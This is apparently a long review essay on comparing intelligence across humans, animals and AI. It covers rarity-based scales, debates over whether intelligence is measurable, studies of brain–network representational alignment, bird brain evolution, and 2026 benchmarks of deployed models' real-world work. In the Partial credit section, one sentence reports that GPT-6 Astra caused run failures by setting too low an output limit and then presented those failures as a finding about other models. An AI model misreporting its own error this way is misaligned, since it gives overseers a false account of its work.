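The questions in all five sources are written, so no animal could answer them. Researchers could apply the same formula to tasks without words, such as the detours and hidden rewards in Animal-AI, by measuring what share of people succeed, but nearly everyone would. A task that 99 percent of people can do is at level 0.004, and one that 90 percent can do is at level 0.05. Because the scale measures how rare an ability is among humans, and hardly any human lacks the abilities that worms lack, most of the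 difference between a worm and a chimpanzee would fit into the first twentieth of a level.

Using the logarithm of the odds of success would stretch out this end of the scale, because odds of 9 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1 would be roughly equal steps apart. This stops working for tasks that every healthy person can do, where many of the interesting differences between animals begin.

At the other end, some animals can do things that no human can. Pigeons have found their way home from more than 100 kilometres away. If no person can do this without instruments, *p* is zero and the level is infinite. The highest finite level is about 9.9, for something that only one of the world's 8.3 billion people can do. A pigeon would therefore have a level near zero on most abilities but an infinite level on homing, which would make its average infinite.

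Pothos and Widdows argue that we wouldn't call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, just as we wouldn't call a person intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution gives these skills to nearly every member of the species. But the same rule might also exclude language, the ability that does most to set humans apart, since nearly every child learns to talk and, on Macphail's account, an inborn device makes this possible.

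AI systems already have abilities beyond the top of the scale. No person can beat the best chess programs, so a program that always beats them and one that usually does would both score infinity. The scale would stop measuring progress in an ability once AI passed the best human. Researchers could extend the fitted line and call a task level 12 because of what it demands, but "one person in a trillion" couldn't be meant literally, because there are far fewer people than that.

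Scales based on the task itself don't have these limits. Researchers can measure memory by the length of the list remembered, and navigation by the distance covered, for a bee, a pigeon, a person or a robot. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) similarly propose comparing all living things and machines by how far their goals extend in space and time, along with other dimensions such as the variety of ways they can reach a goal. A bacterium follows the concentration of sugar, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century. They stress that an agent can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A honeybee can navigate over a large area but may look only a short way into the future.

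Researchers can measure any species in kilometres or seconds, but they can't convert one unit into the other. Romero and colleagues compare their work to James Watt's horsepower, which put different sources of power on one scale. They convert between abilities using how rare each one is among humans, which works reasonably well for systems whose abilities are within the human range. To include animals and superhuman machines, researchers would have to give up either the common unit or the single scale.

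### Whether intelligence is a quantity

All these scales assign numbers to abilities, but this doesn't prove that abilities come in amounts that can be measured. Brock takes this objection from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks end to end. Whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific question, and Michell accused psychologists of building instruments without answering it first.

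Brock's main example is IQ, which measures how far someone is above or below the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. He compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them can scratch the others. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum.

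People who build AI often talk as if intelligence could be measured on a single scale. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Every tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in equal steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a clever high-school student. Brock objects that growing up is a series of different changes, which need not all lie along one line.

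The population-based scale runs into the same difficulty. Romero and colleagues call it a ratio scale, and the rarity of success is a ratio quantity, but equal steps in rarity may not be equal steps in ability. People who are one in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 have IQs of about 119, 135, 146, 156 and 164. Each step is a tenfold increase in rarity, but the IQ difference shrinks from 16 points to 8. Both scales rank people in the same order, and the test results give no reason to prefer either.

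Spearman's general factor, usually cited in reply to Michell, is good evidence for a common cause, or several overlapping ones, but it doesn't show that the cause comes in amounts that add up. Romero and colleagues reply more convincingly that people also had to invent units of length and temperature, and did so by agreeing on reference points such as the size of the Earth or the freezing and boiling of water. They see no reason in principle why mental abilities should be different.

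Brock's own example supports their case. The Mohs scale is ordinal because a scratch test can't show how much harder one mineral is than another. We can say that diamond is four times as hard as corundum only because someone found another way to measure hardness. Likewise, intelligence could come in amounts even if a test of it is only ordinal.

Agreeing on reference points was not enough to measure temperature, however. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water give different readings in between, because the two liquids expand differently. Physicists could tell which was more accurate only after they had a theory of heat that defined temperature without relying on any particular liquid. Psychologists have no comparable theory of intelligence, so they cannot tell which of two tests is right when the tests place a person and a machine different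 distances apart.

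## Whether artificial networks and brains are converging

No theory settles which test is right, so some researchers instead compare what happens inside brains and artificial networks. Several report that the two are converging, meaning that networks become more like brains as AI improves. If that were generally true, similarity to a brain could serve as a measure of progress. But people use "converging" for three different claims, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

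### Performance, representation and mechanism

Convergence in performance means that people and machines come to get more similar scores or make more similar mistakes. Convergence in internal representation means that brains and networks come to represent the world in the same way, so that two pictures that produce similar activity in a brain also produce similar activity in a network. Convergence in mechanism means that brains and networks come to use the same processes to work out answers or to learn.

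Two librarians might find any book equally fast while arranging the books differently, one by subject and the other by size. Even if both shelve by subject, they may have arrived at that arrangement through different processes, one by reading every book and the other by copying a catalogue.

Neural networks show the same gaps. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which systems behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. Brain recordings provide evidence that representations can match while mechanisms differ, but this evidence depends on how researchers compare a brain with a network.

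### How researchers measure brain alignment

Brain alignment is how well the internal activity of an artificial network predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. Most of the work concerns vision. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, followed a typical procedure:

1. They took recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. The recordings covered 3,200 pictures, with 50 showings of each to average out random fluctuations.
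2. They ran a neural network on the same pictures and saved the activity of the units (artificial neurons) in one layer.
3. Using four fifths of the pictures, they found the weights that best turned the units' activity into the activity at each recording site.
4. They used those weights to predict the responses to the remaining fifth, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They repeated this until every fifth had served as the test.
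5. They corrected the correlation for noise in the recordings, squared it, and averaged the results over all the sites.

The prediction in the third step is a weighted sum:

predicted response = *w*₁ × unit 1 + *w*₂ × unit 2 + … + *w*ₙ × unit *n*

Suppose the predictions for one neuron correlate with its actual responses at 0.6, but the recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model could reach only 0.85. The corrected correlation is 0.71 (0.6 ÷ 0.85), and its square is 0.5. Researchers would say the network explains 50 percent of the neuron's variance, or half of the variation in its response from one picture to the next.

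Other groups differ in the details. *Brain-Score*, a public ranking of vision models, uses the median correlation without squaring it, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). The ranking averages each neuron's activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears.

A network that explains 50 percent of the variance isn't halfway to being a brain. Part of that figure comes from the weights, which researchers choose separately for each neuron. Researchers also usually report the layer that fits best. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* points out that the procedure also assumes that one layer of the network corresponds to one area of the brain, though modern networks have far more layers than the visual system has areas.

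Researchers can compare a network with a brain without fitting weights. For every pair of pictures, they calculate how similar the network's two responses are, then do the same for the brain's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two resulting tables of similarities and gives a score of 1 if they match exactly, apart from overall scale. It works even when the network and the brain recording have different numbers of units.

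### The 630 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, used CKA to compare 630 AI models with human brains. They posted the study in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The brain data came from four people who looked at photographs of natural scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Vision models received the same photographs, and language models received captions for them. The comparison covered 180 regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and produced more than 60 million measurements.

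| Type of model | Number | Correlation between performance and brain alignment | The same, controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 36 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Vision | 594 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that the better language models were nearly always better aligned with brains, not that they are 89 percent similar to brains. The correlation could be that high even if alignment rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1.

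Model size also accounts for a large part of the pattern. Controlling for size reduces the share of variation that capability and alignment have in common (the squared correlation) from 79 to 29 percent for language models and from 28 to 10 percent for vision models. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment depends on capability rather than on the number of parameters. Their figures support the weaker claim that capability matters in addition to size.

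The best language models reached the "noise ceiling", the highest score that the noise in the scans allows, in 88 percent of brain regions. But each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so a network could reach the ceiling without matching any individual neuron. The ceiling is also lower, and so easier to reach, in regions that respond unreliably to pictures.

Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and found that alignment tended to rise before performance did. Earlier alignment helped predict later performance in nine of ten cases, while earlier performance helped predict later alignment in only three. They suggest that brain-like structure forms early and supports later gains, but the order alone doesn't show that one causes the other. A vision network has to detect edges and textures before it can name any object, and brains detect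 edges and textures too. Alignment would therefore rise early even if every other way of recognising objects, however unlike the brain's, started with the same features.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One proposed explanation is that all capable networks end up with the same representation because they all learn about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) names this idea after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will learn the same statistical model of the world that produced them.

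Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. First, a network that has to do many tasks has fewer ways to succeed than a network that has to do only one. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, if there is one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think that larger networks have a stronger tendency to do this.

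They also worked out an idealised case in which the world is made up of separate events and a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity between two observations in the network's representation will depend on how much more often they occur together than expected by chance.

similarity of *a* and *b* = log(*P*(*a* and *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))) + constant

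If two events each occur a tenth of the time and occur together a twentieth of the time, they coincide five times as often as unrelated events would (0.05 ÷ 0.01). If every event also produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the pictures coincide with each other in the same pattern as the captions do, so a network trained on either should learn the same similarities. Colours behave roughly like this. Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how they occur together in photographs, or by how their names occur together in text, gives an arrangement much like the one people perceive.

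The proof requires a one-to-one match between events and observations, a condition that most things meet less well than colours do. A photograph can fit many captions, for example, and vice versa. Huh and colleagues also ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise, or weak agreement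 with major differences left to explain.

### What survives closer measurement

Part of the apparent convergence comes from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks, which have more units per layer, get higher CKA scores even when they have nothing in common. For two layers of *d* units that produce only unrelated random noise in response to *n* pictures, the expected score is roughly:

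CKA from noise alone ≈ *d* ÷ (*d* + *n*)

With 1,000 units and 1,000 pictures, that is 0.5, and with 4,000 units it is 0.8. The units in real networks are correlated, which reduces the inflation, but it still grows with width. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 80-layer networks gives 6,400.

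Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and measuring the similarity again. They repeat this many times and set the new zero at the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed.

corrected score = (observed − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

If a pair of models scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between language models' capability and their CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues no longer saw similarity rise systematically with model size. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout.

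This is a problem for the 630-model study, which also used CKA. Controlling for model size should remove some of the inflation, but parameter count is only a rough guide to a network's width. Shuffling the pictures would be a stricter check on how much of the 0.54 is real.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues gave up too much of the hypothesis. The measures that lost their trend covered the whole set of pictures and also depended on exact distances, so either property could explain the loss. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues linked all the items in each representation into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This count covers the whole set without requiring the distances to agree. More capable models shared more links even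 after the correction, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

The size of the test set matters even more. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so a vision model and a language model may both match a picture of a car with whatever other vehicles are available. With millions of pictures, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pictures, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

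When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the set instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The original test was almost the same, since ten is about 1 percent of its 1,024 items. So models trained on text and models trained on pictures agree about broad categories but disagree about finer detail. Captions of several hundred words don't fix this, because agreement stops improving at 100 to 250 words.

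How far text and vision models appear to have converged depends heavily on the measure. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83 to 92 percent as high as agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent as high on the same data by another measure that ranks all the similarities.

The trend may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, those with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely. The trend partly continued when models were scored on older tests of ordinary language.

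Philosophers raise a separate objection that better measurement would not remove. If a unit responds both to horses and to cows seen in the dark, it might represent horses, or it might represent "horses or cows seen in the dark". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot show which of these it represents, so agreement between two networks does not show that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic account of what they are converging on. Two networks could agree because they learned the same habits of photographers and writers from their training data.

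### Better vision models, worse models of the brain

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the representation that networks are converging on, larger models should match brain data better. For years, improvements in vision models did bring better matches. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that they no longer do.

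Models' alignment with neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex rose with their accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, until they got about 70 percent of the photographs right. At that accuracy, the best models explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate models, alignment fell.

The same thing happened with a second set of recordings, which mapped how neurons responded to different parts of a picture. Of the several hundred models tested, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues found no feature of the more accurate models, such as size, type of network or amount of training data, that explained why some matched the neurons better than others.

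The researchers think the models have learned to use different clues from those people use. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. The researchers then calculated which parts most influenced each model's answer. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the maps of what people highlighted, and more accurate networks did much worse. Some relied on background textures or even writing in the picture.

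These results and the positive correlation across 594 vision models could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues included models with as few as 1.3 million parameters, and a strong rise among weak models can outweigh a fall among the best. The studies also differ in species, recording method and how they score alignment.

Huh and colleagues could reply that they expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well. Labelling photographs is a narrow task, and a shortcut that works for it may be useless for anything else. This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, since someone has to decide how many tasks are enough. It also doesn't explain why the early improvements in the same narrow task made networks more like brains.

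Different training can keep networks from drifting away from brains, however. When Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, their match with monkey neurons improved. More data of the usual kind seems less promising. According to slides from a 2025 seminar at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that scaling up models is not the way to better models of the brain. Larger models do behave more like people when recognising fragmented objects, but their internal representations do not converge with the brain's.

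### Predicting a network from a brain

The usual alignment score measures how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons in the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University reversed this in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in March 2026. They used the same fitting procedure to measure how well neurons in monkeys' IT cortex predict a network's units. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they tested 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, plus 300 drawings and other artistic versions.

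Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. When two monkeys were compared, by contrast, each one's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

A network can predict a brain's neurons well even when the neurons predict the network poorly. Suppose the neurons respond only to shape, while the network has equal numbers of units for shape, texture and background. The network can predict the neurons perfectly, because the fitting procedure gives the texture and background units a weight of zero. The neurons can predict only the shape units, which make up a third of the network. A high score in the usual direction, predicting neurons from the network, therefore shows that the network contains the information in the recorded neurons, but not how much else it contains, since researchers could add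 a thousand units unlike anything in a brain without lowering the score.

Muzellec and Kar found that the network units that biological neurons predicted best were also better than other units at predicting which objects people and monkeys would confuse. This suggests that the networks recognise objects partly as primates do and partly in some other way.

The strongest doubt about this result is that researchers recorded from only a few hundred sites, while IT cortex has many millions of neurons, so information that seems to be missing from the brain may just be missing from the sample. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), which also favours comparing in both directions, warns that small samples could affect predictions from brain to model. The comparison between monkeys partly answers this doubt, since similar samples were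 enough to predict another monkey's neurons. But those neurons came from an equally small sample, which may have missed the same rare kinds of cell. Recording from ten times as many sites would help test this, because the asymmetry should shrink if sampling caused it.

Thobani and colleagues propose setting the standard by comparing real animals with each other. Researchers would find the strictest rules that can still convert one animal's brain activity into another's, then check whether the same rules can convert a model's activity into an animal's and back. A model would pass if it could be mistaken for another member of the species. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a model should differ from a brain no more than individual brains differ from each other.

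Predicting models from brain data has already revealed differences between models that the usual test, predicting brain data from models, misses. Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary vision networks with networks whose units are arranged on a sheet, like neurons in the cortex, and trained to respond similarly to their neighbours. Both kinds predicted human brain scans about equally well. In the other direction, the scans were clearly better at predicting the networks trained with an intermediate emphasis on similarity between neighbours.

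Kar warned that the difference between networks and brains will widen unless researchers correct it, but it can also shrink. Kostousov and colleagues trained one vision network differently, so that most of the variation in its responses was concentrated in fewer dimensions. Neurons then explained 29 percent of the variance in the network's units, up from 12 percent. However, the network became worse at predicting neurons, which is the direction usually tested. The researchers call this loss modest, but the combined scores they report imply a drop from 40 percent or more to about 33 percent. Whether the network became more brain-like therefore depends on how much weight each direction is given.

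### Similar representations, different mechanisms

Even a good match in both directions would be weak evidence that a network works the way the brain does. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found that networks with very different designs predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex almost equally well, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in their scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, got a similar result for nine designs and human brain scans. At most one of the designs can work exactly as the brain does, so the others must score well without doing so.

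Language models predict activity in the human visual system surprisingly well, which led some researchers to suggest that language shapes how people see. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) reports the same comparison for macaques, which have no language. Four people and six monkeys looked at the same 1,000 pictures, and language models predicted the monkeys' visual activity in much the same pattern as the people's. The models' success with people may therefore have nothing to do with human language. Captions mention the objects in a picture, and the neurons of any animal that recognises objects also encode them.

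The way networks learn has also failed a direct test. Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation. The network passes a picture through its layers from first to last and measures the error at the end. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how each connection should change to reduce the error. These calculated changes are called gradients.

If the brain did something similar, signals resembling gradients should appear first in late visual areas and then in early ones. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in people viewing photographs, using fMRI to locate brain activity and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to time it. A vision model's gradients predicted brain activity, mainly in higher visual areas and at later moments. But the order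 and locations did not fit backpropagation, and the result was the same across eight vision models. The researchers conclude that networks and brains may have similar representations but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

The gradients predicted brain activity, but this is weak evidence for backpropagation because gradients depend on the network's ordinary activity, which predicts brain activity anyway. The evidence against backpropagation isn't conclusive either, because people looking at photographs may not be learning much, and a brain could make its corrections later, for example during sleep. The study counts most strongly against the hypothesis that the brain runs backpropagation step by step as each picture arrives.

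The mismatch also depends on whether the animal is using what it has learned. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with neurons in two monkeys and found a poorer match when the monkeys had to identify objects than when they only looked at the same pictures. According to the title, the cause is recurrence, in which signals loop back through the same neurons. Most vision networks lack it.

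Researchers can learn more about mechanism by choosing pictures on which models disagree. Neuroscientists at Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute and elsewhere use AI to create such pictures and show them to people or animals. If two networks give the same answers for every ordinary photograph, but one classifies a strange picture as a dog and the other as a chair, people's answers to that picture can show which network responds more like a person.

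### What birds suggest about machines

Evolution provides another argument for convergence. If complex intelligence evolved more than once, with similar brains each time, there may be only a few ways to build an intelligent system, and engineers might end up using one of them too.

Birds and mammals are the best-studied case. Their last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the layered neocortex, while birds instead have a cluster of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine (*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*) that a bird with a 10-gram brain can nonetheless do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

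Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited their complex circuits from that ancestor. Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that adult birds and mammals have similar circuits and concluded that the circuits have a common origin. Luis Puelles later found that they develop from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they evolved separately. In February 2025, the journal Science published three studies, two of which combined these approaches and one of which compared DNA.

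Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked the development of neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits of birds and mammals were similar, but they had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that the circuits also consist of different types of neuron. But Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls the development of these regions. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved complex circuits largely independently, but with some of the same genetic mechanisms.

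This supports convergence in performance and, to a lesser degree, in how circuits are organised. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence requires particular parts or a particular way of assembling them, since both differed.

The inference from birds to machines is much weaker, because birds and mammals both inherited neurons, the same basic brain regions and similar inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells. Maria Tosches, a neuroscientist at Columbia, said that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain, but added "at least within vertebrates". Octopuses, which are only very distantly related to us, can solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brain structures that look nothing like ours, though even they use neurons, unlike computers.

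Birds and mammals also faced similar problems. Both had to find food, avoid predators and raise young, with a body to control and little energy to spare for thinking. Most AI systems have never had to do this. A language model has to predict text, and during training it can use thousands of times as much power as a brain. If similar problems lead to similar solutions, we have less reason to expect a machine with different problems to arrive at the same solutions as brains. Convergence is more plausible in robots that must see, move and conserve battery power than in language models.

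Another reason for language models to resemble people is that they learn from what people write. Convergent evolution is informative because it happens independently, as when bats and birds each evolved flight. If a language model groups whales with dolphins, as people do, the reason may only be that people write about them together. The correlation of 0.89 between language models' performance and brain alignment fits this explanation at least as well as it fits independent discovery, because a better language model has by definition captured more of the patterns in human writing. Vision models also depend on people, who took the photographs, chose their subjects and often wrote the labels.

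Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. Developers often want AI to reason and behave as people do, so they may keep designs that turn out human-like and drop the rest. Convergence would then reflect the developers' preferences, even if many other kinds of intelligence were possible.

Similarity that comes from copying is still real, and an AI system that has learned to organise the world as people do may be easier to understand and work with. But copying weakens the prediction that future systems will become more like brains, because it gives no reason to expect similarity where people have left no examples. Researchers could test the prediction with a robot that learns only from its own cameras and movements, without human text, photographs or labels. If its internal activity came to match an animal's in both directions, copying could not explain the match.

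## What deployed systems can and cannot do

People who use AI at work care about what it can do, and rarely about whether its internal activity matches a monkey's. The results from 2026 are very uneven. The same systems can solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, yet miscount the mugs in a picture.

### Open problems

AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a computer-checked proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites both results and then documents how leading models fail at tasks most people find easy.

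Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Solving an open problem is unusually good evidence of ability, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. But the success rate is unknown, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failed attempts.

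Which leading model is ahead also depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170 but trails Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

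### Paid freelance work

A computer can check a proof, but a person has to judge whether an advertisement or a floor plan is good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation, video games and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

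An AI agent receives the same brief and files as a professional. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had automated 38, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 99 projects, or 41.3 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

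Many of the early failures were crude. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18 percent of their submissions had corrupted files. Failures in mid-2026 were sometimes harder to spot. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

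Better software around the models accounts for some of the improvement. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not much less than the median price of hiring a professional.

The 41.3 percent figure does not represent all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, and their collection covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The share also depends on whether we count projects or add up their prices. The six projects Manus completed were 2.5 percent of the total by number but 1.2 percent by price. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but would have earned less.

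However, the standard is higher than most people could meet, because each project compares the AI with a specialist. Few people can design a ring, animate an advertisement and edit music at a professional level. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test any one person on all 240 projects, but most freelancers would probably score below 41.3 percent.

Even the speed of this progress is unclear. Agents will complete all 240 projects in about a year and a half if they keep adding the same number each month to those they can complete as they have since October 2025, or in about four months if the automation rate keeps doubling at the same pace as before. Both calculations assume that the remaining projects are no harder for AI than the ones it has already done, which seems unlikely.

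Forecasts based on the length of tasks that AI can complete assume that longer tasks are harder. This holds fairly well for programming. But the Center for AI Safety found that on the freelance projects, models succeeded at least as often on work that took people longer. Models take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

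### Partial credit

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It scored the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

This sounds much better than 41.3 percent, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. Under the all-or-nothing rule of the Remote Labor Index, the same work would have scored zero. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

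Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to learn what still needs a person, but the average score then leaves out AI's clearest success. If Epoch kept removing tasks as AI mastered them, the score could stay at 65 percent while AI took over most of the work.

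The overall conclusion also holds for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

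The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout of the picture. An original question was included only if at least three out of four people could solve it without tools. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times and used the results to estimate three success rates.

| Model | At least one of 16 answers right | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
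|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right, four for each question in a group of four.

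Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and miscounting objects. Giving a model more time to reason did little to improve its visual perception. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision tasks.

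People were most accurate on vision (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematical tasks (76 percent). The models showed the opposite order, with 83 percent on vision and 98 percent on mathematical tasks. People answered the original questions, including some that the researchers later dropped, so their set differed from the models' and only the order of the tasks is comparable. Even so, the tasks that are easiest for people are clearly not the easiest for models.

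The exam is not a fair sample of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, and dropped those that too many people failed. Both choices favor people over AI. Even so, individual people got only 90.8 percent of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on the whole exam.

### From best to reliable performance

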